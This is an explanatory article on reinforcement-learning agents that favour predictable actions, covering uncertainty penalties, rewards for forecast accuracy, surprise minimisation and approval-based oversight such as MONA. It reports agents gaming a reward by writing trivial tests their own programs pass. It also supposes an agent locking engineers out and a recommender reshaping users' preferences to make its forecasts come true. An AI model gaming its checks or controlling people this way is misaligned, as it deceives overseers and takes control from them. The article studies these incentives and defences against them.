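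The advantage was smaller and less consistent on standard tests. Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published methods on 33 datasets for simulated robots, including walking robots, a robotic hand and an ant-like robot in a maze. It achieved the highest average score so far on seven of them, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. Whether it ranked among the best methods depended on the data:

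| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Conservative methods still did better on most of the narrow datasets, which record reasonably good behaviour but little variety. On the 12 datasets in the main walking benchmark, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best conservative method. In the mazes it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best conservative method with an outcome predictor. Ni and colleagues suggest that an ensemble trained on narrow data may poorly represent which models are plausible. There is no particular reason to expect an average over the wrong models to be right, and the agent may spend its early steps testing possibilities that a better ensemble would have excluded.

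One experiment isolated the effect of a penalty by adding it to NEUBAY and keeping everything else the same. On the main walking benchmark, the average score was 80.4 with a penalty coefficient of 0.2, almost the same as with no penalty, but fell to 57.4 with a coefficient of 5. The effect varied widely between datasets. For recordings of a partly trained hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Heavy penalties made performance significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets. In the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0, so a penalty doesn't reliably help with narrow data either.

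This comparison may favour the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to suit it. They chose two of those settings for each dataset by checking performance in the true environment, which a developer with only a fixed record could not do. The conservative methods relied on the same practice. The results are therefore better evidence of what each approach can achieve when well tuned than of what a developer would get at the first attempt.

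NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulated run. The run ends when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its highest level in the recorded data. MOReL also has a threshold, but it penalizes the policy heavily for crossing it. NEUBAY's learning algorithm instead fills in the rest of the return with its current estimate of the value from that point on. An action that leads to situations where the ensemble disagrees can therefore keep a high score.

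Those estimates tend to be too high when nothing penalises unfamiliar actions, and short runs depend on them heavily. If γ is 0.99, the estimate at the end of a 10-step run has a weight of 0.90 in the total, compared with 0.08 after 256 steps. NEUBAY's runs were often between 64 and 512 steps long, and a stricter limit on uncertainty made its agent more prone to overrating its options. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the 10% most uncertain recorded actions would also end a run, the average score on the walking benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

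## Risk aversion that no one specified

An agent can come to prefer actions with less noisy outcomes even if its objective doesn't penalise noise or uncertainty. This can happen when the agent's choices determine which results it learns from, or when an evaluator scores one forecast instead of the whole range of outcomes. In some conditions, the same mechanisms favour noisy actions.

### An unlucky start

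Suppose the maintenance agent scores each kind of repair by the average of its past results and always picks the kind with the higher score. With the invented probabilities used before, patches are worth 0.61 and rewrites 0.72, so the agent should rewrite. The log holds 400 patches, so the agent's score for them is accurate. But it holds only three rewrites, and there is a 28% chance that they average less than 0.61. In that case the agent applies only patches from then on, so its score for rewrites never changes.

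If the three rewrites had gone unusually well, the agent would have kept rewriting, and the new results would have pulled the score down toward 0.72. Acting on an overestimate corrects it, but an underestimate makes the agent less likely to run the trials that would correct it. If every rewrite were worth exactly 0.72, the agent would never make this mistake.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then never sits on any stove again, even a cold one. The paper shows that learners who repeat what has worked develop a bias against risky and novel options, which can look like a dislike of risk or change. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad.

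A learner can come to underestimate an option by trying it less after bad early results, even without abandoning it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose results are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above 0, but only once more if they average below. The expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17, after a start that averages 1, and −2/3, or −0.67, after a start that averages −1. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones have more effect on the final estimate because fewer results follow them. Across all starts, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below 0. The bias in this example is proportional to the standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of 5, the expected average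 would be −0.71.

Denrell proved that the final average is too low in expectation for any distribution of results, as long as a better start always leads to more trials. The error fades as the learner collects more data. Bayesian learners, who apply the right amount of shrinkage, are not too pessimistic on average. But when the payoffs and the prior are both normal, most of them still end up rating the option below its prior average. The minority who rate it above that average have more data and hold more extreme estimates, which offset the majority's low ones.

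This downward bias can coexist with the optimizer's curse. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that trying better-looking actions more often biases an action's average result downward, while choosing which action to report based on its results biases that average upward, so the net bias can be in either direction.

The shape of the noise also affects which actions a learner prefers. Denrell's earlier paper *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a learner can come to prefer a sure thing to an equally good symmetric gamble even while following an optimal learning policy, but that a gamble with rare, large losses can have the opposite effect. For example, if a gamble pays 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 9, its average payoff is 0, but after five tries 59% of learners have seen only wins and rate it above a sure payoff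 of 0. An agent that learns this way could therefore favour, rather than avoid, actions that usually work and occasionally fail badly.

### A theorem about a simple learner

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves how strong the preference can become under epsilon-greedy, a widely used learning rule. In round t, the agent picks an action at random with probability εₜ, and otherwise picks the action with the best average reward so far.

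Their theorem assumes that εₜ shrinks to 0, but slowly enough that the sum of all the εₜ is infinite, so the agent never stops exploring. One action has a fixed payoff, and the payoffs of the others follow continuous, symmetric distributions whose averages are no higher. Then the probability that the agent chooses the action with the fixed payoff approaches 1, even if some of the others are equally good on average. The result also holds when the alternative is a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability.

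Suppose the alternative to that gamble is a sure payoff of 0, and let X be the agent's total winnings from gambling so far. When X is above 0, the gamble's average payoff so far is higher than the sure payoff, so the agent gambles in almost every round. When X is below 0, the agent gambles only with probability εₜ/2. If εₜ is 1/t, an agent whose X stayed below 0 would gamble about seven times in the first million rounds. X therefore changes often when it is above 0 and rarely when it is below, so it spends most of its time below.

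The proof uses the last time X crossed 0, which typically recedes further into the past as the rounds go by. For X to be above 0 now, it must have stayed there since that crossing while the agent gambled in nearly every round. The chance that a fair random walk stays positive for n steps falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so this becomes very unlikely. X can easily stay below 0 for the same period, because the agent hardly gambles while it is there.

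This is subtler than the maintenance agent's mistake. The epsilon-greedy agent tries the gamble infinitely often, and its estimate converges to the correct value of 0. But the estimate is nearly always slightly too low, and because the two actions are equally good, even a tiny error can decide between them.

The preference does not lower the average reward when the actions are equally good. In one simulation, however, Haupt and Narayanan had the agent choose between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble with rewards anywhere from −1 to 1.2, averaging 0.1. In theory, the agent is guaranteed to prefer the gamble eventually, but it stayed risk-averse for a long time first. In other simulations, where every action's reward was noisy, the agent still favoured the less noisy actions, though not exclusively.

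### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction divides each payoff by the square root of the probability the agent had of choosing that action at the time. If the agent had a 1% chance of gambling, a win counts as 10 instead of 1. X moves in only one round out of a hundred, but ten times as far, so its variance per round is 0.01 × 10² = 1, the same as when the agent gambles every time. In the long run, X is equally likely to be above or below 0, and the agent chooses each action half the time.

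The proof covers only two actions that both average 0, one of which has a certain outcome. It also requires εₜ to shrink more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed when there was a third action or too little exploration.

Dividing by the probability itself is the standard way to remove bias from an estimated average. When Haupt and Narayanan simulated this, the agent came to prefer the gamble. A win at 1% probability now counts as 100, so the variance per round is 0.01 × 100² = 100, and X does not stay negative for long. Unbiased estimates of two actions therefore do not guarantee an unbiased choice between them.

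The other correction, optimism, adds a bonus to each action's average:

ρ√(log t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and ρ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for a neglected action grows until the agent tries it again. This is an uncertainty penalty with the sign reversed. Optimism makes the agent risk-neutral among any number of equally good actions, provided that ρ is large enough. In the simulations, 2 was enough and 0.02 was not.

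### Predictors that learn only from approved actions

Unlike a table of averages, an outcome predictor may learn something about rewrites from the results of other repairs, which could correct a bad start. The closest evidence on whether this would happen comes from research on lending, where a bank has to grant a loan to find out whether the applicant repays it.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that a predictor can stay wrong permanently if it approves only the cases it rates above a cut-off and learns only from those. In their construction, a tenth of the cases have features that give the predictor no information about the rest, and these cases are slightly better than the cut-off. There is a fixed chance that noise in the initial data puts their rating below the cut-off. If that happens, the predictor rejects them all,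 and results from the other cases cannot change their rating. Where the two groups have more in common, results from one can help correct the predictor's rating of the other.

They also used ten datasets to compare this predictor with one that approved uncertain cases if they might plausibly be good enough. Allowing for uncertainty reduced the losses in all 20 of the main tests with linear models and in 17 of 20 with logistic models. The comparison somewhat favours the second predictor, since they tuned it for each test and the plain predictor had nothing to tune.

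*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy for neural networks. Before rejecting a case, the system retrains the network as if that case had turned out well, and approves it if the retrained network predicts a good outcome. This changed rejections to approvals three to five times as often for good cases as for bad ones. Only approved cases reveal their outcomes, so the system can learn from a mistaken approval but not from a mistaken rejection. However, *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) notes that optimism increases the number of mistaken approvals, and a single mistaken approval by the maintenance agent could stop the billing system.

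These lending experiments show that underrated cases can stay underrated, but none of them compares noisy cases with steady ones. Denrell's calculations show that noise makes the underrating worse. Together, these findings suggest, but do not establish, that an outcome predictor would come to favour low-noise actions if it learned only from the results of highly rated ones. This is most plausible when the predictor has few records of an action and learns little about it from other actions.

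How the developer chooses the predictor's data also matters. Lin and colleagues calibrate on top-rated proposals, so their data has the one-sided structure that causes the problem. In Gao and colleagues' full training method, the predictor also learns only from actions the agent carries out, but the agent carries out the first action its policy samples, whatever the rating, and tries different actions at randomly chosen points. This weakens the feedback but doesn't remove it, because the ratings help train the policy and so make low-rated actions rarer in later data. A developer who can test the rejected actions in a copy of the environment can counter the problem more directly. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* implies that learners take more risks when they also see what the options they passed over would have produced.

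### Scoring the average forecast

Even an evaluator that never learns from its choices can favour steady actions if it reduces the forecast to a single outcome. Suppose an action leads to an outcome of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the predictor reports only the average, 5. If an outcome o has a value of o²/10, the evaluator gives the action a score of 2.5. The correct score is 5, the average of the two possible values, 0 and 10. The evaluator would therefore wrongly prefer an alternative with a certain score of 3.

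Now suppose the value is √o. The average forecast scores 2.24, but the correct score is 1.58, so this time the noisy action wrongly beats an alternative with a sure score of 2.

The direction of the error depends on the curvature of the value function u. If each extra unit of outcome is worth more than the last, scoring the average forecast underrates noisy actions. If each extra unit is worth less, it overrates them. For moderate noise, the gap is approximately

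correct score − score of the average ≈ ½ × u″(average outcome) × variance of the outcome

where u″ is the second derivative, a measure of curvature. For o²/10 this gives ½ × 0.2 × 25 = 2.5, which is the exact gap. The error grows with outcome noise, and more data will not remove it, because the predictor already has the average right.

There is no error if the value is a straight-line function of the outcome. Wan, Abbas and colleagues proved this in *Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) for predictors that forecast the average of each feature in a list. They argue that the condition is less restrictive than it looks, because a designer can choose the features. In the example above, the predictor could also forecast the average of o²/10, and the evaluator would then get the correct score of 5.

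Average forecasts can also cause errors when the agent can respond to what happens. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that they can fail in noisy environments if the planner rates each possible next action and takes the best, even if each rating is a linear function. Suppose the maintenance agent can run a test that shows which of two equally likely faults is causing the crashes. The right repair for the fault is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent would always choose correctly after the test, so the test leads to a value of 1. But the average forecast is an equal mixture of the two test results, and either repair scores 0.5 given that mixture. This error never favours the unpredictable action, and it lowers the scores of the tests whose results would be most useful.

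### Scoring one likely outcome

A predictor that writes text usually describes one likely outcome, as Gao and colleagues' predictor does, because it cannot output the average of two web pages. The error then depends on whether that outcome is better or worse than the average outcome.

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who can ask for $90 or $80. The buyer would accept the first price with a probability of 60% and the second with a probability of 90%. Acceptance is the most likely response to both, so a seller who considers only the most likely response asks for $90. This is the riskier choice, and its expected revenue is $54, compared with $72 for asking $80.

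They also trained language models to predict responses in negotiations and other social situations. In a simulated marketplace, agents acting for customers averaged a utility of 206 with a predictor that gave one response, and 261 with a similarly trained one that gave several responses and their probabilities. Agents averaged only 209 with a predictor that directly output the expected results, but 256 when they used the average of 30 separately sampled forecasts. Good averages were evidently useful, and the models may have estimated them better by working through the possible responses. Agents with single forecasts made worse decisions, but the utilities don't show whether they took more risks.

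An agent can make a similar mistake about the present by treating its best guess about the current state as certain. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent that cannot observe everything relevant to its task. When the agent acted as if the most likely hidden state were certain, it went into loops and took an average of 239 minutes per task, compared with about 28 for planners that looked one to six steps ahead. An agent that is certain of its guess sees no benefit in checking it, so when the guess is wrong, it can keep repeating the wrong action.

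## Rewarding actions for matching their predictions

A developer can also deliberately make predictability part of the objective. The uncertainty penalties described earlier use the predictor's estimated uncertainty before the outcome occurs. Three other methods compare its predictions with actual outcomes and reward the policy when they match. These methods measure the match differently, so they favour different actions.

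### Subtracting the entropy rate

Jarne Ornia and colleagues, whose simulated cars stopped overtaking, train a policy to maximise

expected return − k × entropy rate

where k sets how much return the agent should give up for more predictable behaviour. To estimate the entropy rate, they train a predictor f to forecast the next state and then measure its errors. Each action a in state s adds a penalty in proportion to

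log E[(f(s, a) − s′)²]

where s′ is the state that actually follows.

The expected squared error includes both outcome noise and model error, so the agent has a reason to avoid random situations and ones the predictor has not yet learned. The penalty for unlearned situations should fade as the predictor learns from the agent's new experience, but more slowly for those the agent avoids.

Because the bonus is logarithmic, it rises by the same amount when the squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.001 as when it falls from 100 to 10, since the proportional improvement is the same. The bonus has no upper limit in principle, so an agent in very predictable surroundings still gains by making them more predictable.

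Unlike ordinary scoring, the penalty also covers features of the state that don't affect the task, so a software rewrite would lose points for every irrelevant detail it changed unpredictably.

On the simulated motorway, the most heavily penalised cars drove about 10% slower than cars trained by the same algorithm without the penalty. Their runs lasted 29.6 steps on average instead of 24.4, and their total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9, although they earned less per step because the task rewards speed. Driving more predictably did not lower total reward in this case, presumably because erratic driving also causes crashes.

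### Staying where the model looks realistic

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the predictor and the policy on a single shared objective. They add a classifier, a third network that estimates the probability C that a step came from the real environment and not from the predictor. For each imagined step, the policy receives approximately

log r + log(C / (1 − C))

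where r is the task reward. If the classifier cannot tell real steps from imagined ones, C is 0.5 and the second term is 0. If C is 0.1, the second term is −2.2, which cancels out a ninefold increase in the task reward.

With a perfect classifier, the second term equals the logarithm of the outcome's true probability divided by its predicted probability. On average it penalises model error and ignores outcome noise. A predictor that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads incurs no penalty, but one that gives it 90% incurs an average penalty of 0.37. The entropy rate would count the coin as unpredictable in both cases. (The logarithm of r does make variable rewards less attractive, but that is a separate effect.)

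Eysenbach and colleagues tested the classifier term in a small grid world with obstacles. They forced the predictor to make the same forecast for every square in a 3 × 3 block, so it wrongly gave the agent some chance of moving through walls. With the classifier term, the policy kept away from the obstacles, where the forecasts were unrealistic, and reached the goal. Without it, the policy tried to go through a wall and failed.

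On larger simulated robot tasks, where the agent could collect new data, the same term made performance worse. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that it is the exact opposite of an exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for visiting places where its model is wrong. In their main robot experiments, they removed the term from the policy's reward, and their method matched or beat earlier ones. Those results support the new way of training the predictor, but they don't show that steering the policy toward realistic forecasts helps.

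### Points for an accurate forecast

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, reward accuracy most directly. Their main task is to design molecules with a good combination of five properties, such as being easy to synthesise. A language model proposes a molecule and predicts its properties and overall score, and then an evaluation program calculates the actual values. The reward for each step is

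(1 − α) × score + α × prediction accuracy

Suppose one candidate has a score of 0.9 and a prediction accuracy of 0.5, while another has a score of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.95. If the reward gives accuracy a weight of α and score a weight of 1 − α, their rewards are 0.9 − 0.4α and 0.7 + 0.25α. The lower-scoring candidate earns the higher reward once α exceeds 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. Li and colleagues set α at 0.2, so the higher-scoring candidate still wins, by 0.82 to 0.75. But if the more predictable candidate had a score of 0.8, it would win by 0.83 to 0.82. At this setting, a candidate that scores 0.1 lower than another earns a higher reward if its accuracy is more than 0.4 higher.

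This reward removes the main cause of model exploitation, because the score comes from a real evaluation and overrating a candidate doesn't raise its reward. However, it penalises results for being better than predicted as much as for being worse, so an unexpected discovery gets a lower reward than an equally good result that the model predicted. If accuracy is 1 minus the size of the error, a candidate with a score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.76 when the model predicts 0.7, but only 0.66 when the model predicts 0.2.

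Over five runs, the system's best molecule had an average score of 4.385, compared with 4.214 for the strongest rival method. Most of the improvement seems to have come from making predictions, rather than from the reward for getting them right. An agent that used tools but made no predictions averaged 4.071, and the same agent averaged 4.329 when it had to predict each result first. Neither version used reinforcement learning, so neither received the accuracy reward. The full system added both and scored only 0.056 higher, which is less than the variation between runs. Predicting first did not help an older language model that proposed molecules in a single round; its average fell from 3.966 to 3.935.

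If the accuracy reward pushed the model toward easy candidates, its molecules might become more alike. The full system, which received that reward, had a diversity of 0.476, with wide variation. Diversity was 0.479 for the agent without predictions and 0.333 for the agent with them. The accuracy reward cannot explain this difference because neither agent received it, and the difference may be due to chance, since the 0.333 figure has a standard deviation of 0.192 across five runs.

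Li and colleagues also found that prediction errors fell as the system interacted with the evaluator. The model may have become better at predicting, or it may have begun to propose molecules that were easier to predict. The experiments did not separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by training the system with and without the accuracy reward, then having an independent predictor forecast the scores of both sets of molecules. The formula creates the incentive, but without such a test we can't tell whether it changed the model's choices.

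The system limits the possible damage by keeping a population of good molecules as starting points for new proposals and selecting them only by their real scores and properties. An excellent molecule that the model predicted poorly can therefore stay in the population, even if the model gets little reward for proposing it.

### Making the surroundings predictable

An agent can earn a reward for predictability by choosing actions with predictable results or by making its surroundings easier to predict. The second strategy can require unusual actions.

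Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was for being in familiar states. (The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".) During each run, a simple model keeps track of the states the agent has visited. When the agent enters a new state s, it receives

log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the model gives to that state.

Their example is a robot that stands outdoors in changing weather and can build a shelter. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of weather, so each step outdoors carries a penalty of log 4, or about 1.4. Building the shelter takes 20 steps through unfamiliar states, each with a probability of 1% and a penalty of 4.6, and steps inside carry almost no penalty. On these invented numbers, which ignore the time the model needs to adapt, the robot's total penalty is lower than if it had stayed outside once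 it has spent 47 steps indoors. An agent that considers only the next few steps would therefore stay outside, while one that looks far enough ahead would build the shelter because it makes the future more predictable.

In the video game *Tetris*, falling blocks soon fill the board with changing patterns unless the player clears them. The surprise-minimising agent learned to play almost perfectly, matching an agent trained on the game's real reward. In *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it accepted more surprise early on while it searched for doors to a safe room, but it found the room only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploration.

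The method suits these games because they constantly disrupt a player who does nothing. Berseth and colleagues warn that where nothing happens unless the agent acts, the agent may find a trivial solution, such as staying put. For this reason, they expected the method to do poorly on most of the Atari games they examined.

The surprise-minimising reward would penalise the maintenance agent that strictly alternates between two billing servers, because it spends half its time in each state, even though its entropy rate is 0. Jarne Ornia and colleagues chose the entropy rate partly because they wanted agents to behave regularly, not just avoid changing surroundings.

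*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds this surprise-minimising reward to an ordinary task reward in transactive control, which manages electricity demand through prices. In a simulation, giving the surprise-minimising reward a weight of 0.12 made energy use more consistent. In a real building, that would mean making the occupants' behaviour more consistent.

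### The dark room

An agent rewarded only for avoiding surprise might go somewhere nothing happens. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the dark room problem, and they first raised it about people. Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the mind's central aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why, on these theories, anyone would leave a dark, silent, empty room. Hunger is not enough of an answer because, as the philosopher Colin Klein points out in a passage they quote, a person in the room could predict perfectly well that they would get hungrier and then die.

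One reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that living things have built-in expectations, such as normal blood sugar, so most would find confinement in a dark room very surprising. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, add that these expectations have to be optimistic. The body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and the mismatch drives the search for food.

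Sun and Firestone accept that such a prediction would get people out of the room, but they object that the same kind of explanation could be given for any behaviour. One could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, instead argue that minimising error over a long period requires exploration, because an agent that learns about the world now can make better predictions later. In their mathematical version, the quantity to minimise includes a term that rewards expected gains in information. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters, one of Sun and Firestone's examples, but argue that it produces models with testable predictions.

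A developer can use either idea without having to explain human behaviour. Built-in expectations would work like goals, and the information term like an exploration bonus. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) uses the information term in an artificial agent. Its basic objective would keep the agent wherever it predicts the least surprise, so the method includes a parameter that sets how strongly expected information gain influences the agent's actions.

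So a pure reward for predictability favours a dark room if there is one, and other parts of the objective have to give the agent a reason to leave it. For the maintenance agent, the dark room might be a policy of refusing every change to the billing software. With a reward like WMLLM's and α at 0.2, perfect accuracy contributes at most 0.2 to the reward, so a sufficiently valuable repair would still earn more than refusing.

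### Making people predictable

People are often the least predictable part of an agent's surroundings. Suppose the maintenance agent earns points for accurately forecasting next week's crashes, but engineers keep releasing new features at irregular times. The agent could learn to anticipate the releases or, if it has the necessary permissions, lock the engineers out. If the lockout raises forecast accuracy from 0.60 to 0.95 and α is 0.2, the agent gains 0.07. The lockout is then worthwhile for the agent unless locking the engineers out lowers the real score by more than about 0.09. The agent could therefore end up controlling people without having been given that goal, because doing so is one way to make its forecasts come true.

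This incentive remains even when forecasts are honest. If an event has probability p, the best possible forecast has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a 90% chance and about 0.01 for a 99% chance. Even a perfect forecaster therefore scores better when the event is nearly certain. The forecast itself can sometimes make it so, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money.

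The best-known version of this worry concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see online. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to change its users' preferences so that they become more predictable. Suppose a user wants sport on half the days and music on the others, and the system cannot predict which they will want on a given day. Its best guess gets a click half the time. If the user comes to want sport every day, the system can get a click almost every time.

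A system trained on clicks, however, is rewarded for a user's predictability only when it leads to more clicks. A user who ignores every recommendation is perfectly predictable but gives the system no reward. An erratic user who clicks often would bring it more reward than a predictable one who seldom does.

Russell identifies a plausible incentive but does not establish how strongly it affects real platforms. Better forecasts of a user's clicks would not settle this, because the system may just have collected more data about someone whose preferences stayed the same. A fairer test would compare the system's users with similar people who see unpersonalised recommendations, and have an independent predictor forecast both groups' choices.

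### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

One response is to train the predictor so that influencing events cannot improve its training results. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design from LawZero, an AI safety organisation. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed collection of data. Its training loss depends only on those data and on its prior assumptions, so changing the world could not reduce the loss.

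The design also prohibits less obvious kinds of feedback. Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and release one. If they picked the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, they could unknowingly favour one that made its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to choose between versions using only the fixed data. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

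The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. A user might ask how customers would react if a bank published a particular forecast, and the predictor would treat publication like any other action. It would receive no reward for preferring one reaction to another.

Bengio and colleagues support the design with a conditional proof. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

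C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The inequality says little unless both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors. These are arguments about a proposed design, not measurements of a working system.

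If the design works, it removes the predictor's incentive to make the world match its forecasts, but a policy that uses those forecasts can still have the same incentive. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on their predictor outside the scope of the paper. Suppose the maintenance agent uses a perfectly honest predictor but earns points when results match the forecasts. It still gains by locking out the engineers, because crashes will become more regular once they are gone and the predictor will correctly forecast this.

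The obvious remedy is to reward the predictor for accuracy and the policy only for results. This is harder in WMLLM, where one language model both predicts and acts. A developer could have the model write several forecasts for the same molecule and reward the most accurate, so the choice of molecule could not affect the comparison. A separate comparison, based only on real scores, would train the model to choose better molecules. Li and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

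Even then, the policy would have an incentive to control people whenever that improved the results it was trained to achieve. If new features cause some of the crashes and the score counts only crashes, locking out the engineers improves the score, whether or not the agent is rewarded for predictability.

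## Judging actions by what an overseer can foresee

In the methods so far, a trained model makes the forecast, and more data can improve it. The person in charge can also make the forecast. An engineer reads the maintenance agent's proposal, works out what it would probably lead to and rates it, and the agent learns to propose actions that get high ratings. An action gets no credit for benefits the engineer cannot foresee, even if those benefits are certain and the agent has predicted them perfectly. This kind of feedback therefore directly favours legible actions, whose effects the engineer can understand.

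### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike an ordinary chess program, which plays the moves that win, an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer expects to win. It can still play better than the overseer, because recognising a good move is easier than finding one, but it cannot use a move whose strength the overseer would never recognise.

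Judging actions by what an overseer can foresee is attractive because mistakes should do less damage. A developer who specifies a goal carelessly may get an agent that pursues the wrong goal with great skill, while an overseer who judges actions carelessly is more likely to get a mediocre agent.

The overseer's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake, because marking actions only as right or wrong can favour a small chance of disaster. Suppose an engineer knows whether last year's invoices are backed up, while the agent assigns a 99% probability that they are. Deleting the originals is the best way to free disk space if there is a backup, and a disaster if there isn't. If the engineer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, deletion has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent deletes the files. If the engineer instead rates a safe deletion 1, leaving the files alone 0.9 and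 destroying the only copy −100, the expected rating of deletion falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the agent leaves the files alone.

Actions that work for reasons the overseer cannot find are a harder problem. Suppose that changing an obscure memory setting reliably reduces crashes, but specialists would need months to discover why. An overseer who approves only what they understand will not allow the change. The agent may be unable to explain it either, because it may have learned the pattern from thousands of cases without learning the cause.

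The overseer could instead approve the change because the software logged fewer crashes after similar changes. But the setting may have prevented crashes or merely stopped the software from logging them, and an overseer who doesn't understand the setting can't tell which. Refusing such actions reduces performance, while accepting them on their record brings back the risk that approval was supposed to remove.

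Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built on Christiano's idea to deal with agents that interfere with their ratings. At each step, their agent samples two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and gets a rating for the other. Suppose pressing a certain button adds 10 to every rating. An ordinary agent that presses the button learns that doing so earns 10 extra points. With separate sampling, the extra points go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so on average they don't change how the actions rank.

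The proof requires that tampering shifts all the ratings in a given state by the same amount. It also assumes that the user can judge the long-term effects of actions accurately, so it does not help with actions the user cannot understand.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used approval as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Their paper, *MONA*, is named for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They were most concerned about multi-step hacks, where an early step that looks harmless lets a later one earn a high reward.

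Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

and MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

r_immediate(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not reinforce earlier actions, so the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways the overseer has approved. The overseer can spend a long time on the estimate and even commission research, but must not use what happened after the action.

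Using a diagram of causes and effects, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about that action. MONA doesn't protect against a hack that fits into a single step, so developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. The agent might also still carry out a longer hack, because it might come across one by accident or have learned a tendency to cheat from some other part of its training.

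An agent guided by an overseer's approval can still perform better than the overseer. Suppose the approval term equals the reward that an expert would earn after each action. Farquhar and colleagues show that the resulting policy then earns at least as much as the expert from every state, because at each step it can choose a better action than the expert would. This works only if the expert correctly predicts where each action leads.

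### Tests, boxes and a camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary training and MONA used the same ratings, and differed only in that ordinary training also counted the program's reward towards the reward for the tests.

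The test rating had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough and trivial tests both get a rating of 0.9, but the agent's programs pass only 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, writing thorough tests earns a total of 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69, and writing trivial ones earns 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09. Under MONA, both earn 0.09 at the first step, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

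Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA on 649 problems. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing the same trivial test ten times. One of them, asked to sort a list, tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Ordinary agents earned higher measured rewards than MONA agents but did worse on high-quality tests they had not written. The starting point was artificial, because the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. In another language-model experiment, on loan decisions, agents with ordinary training relied on information they were supposed to ignore, while MONA agents did not.

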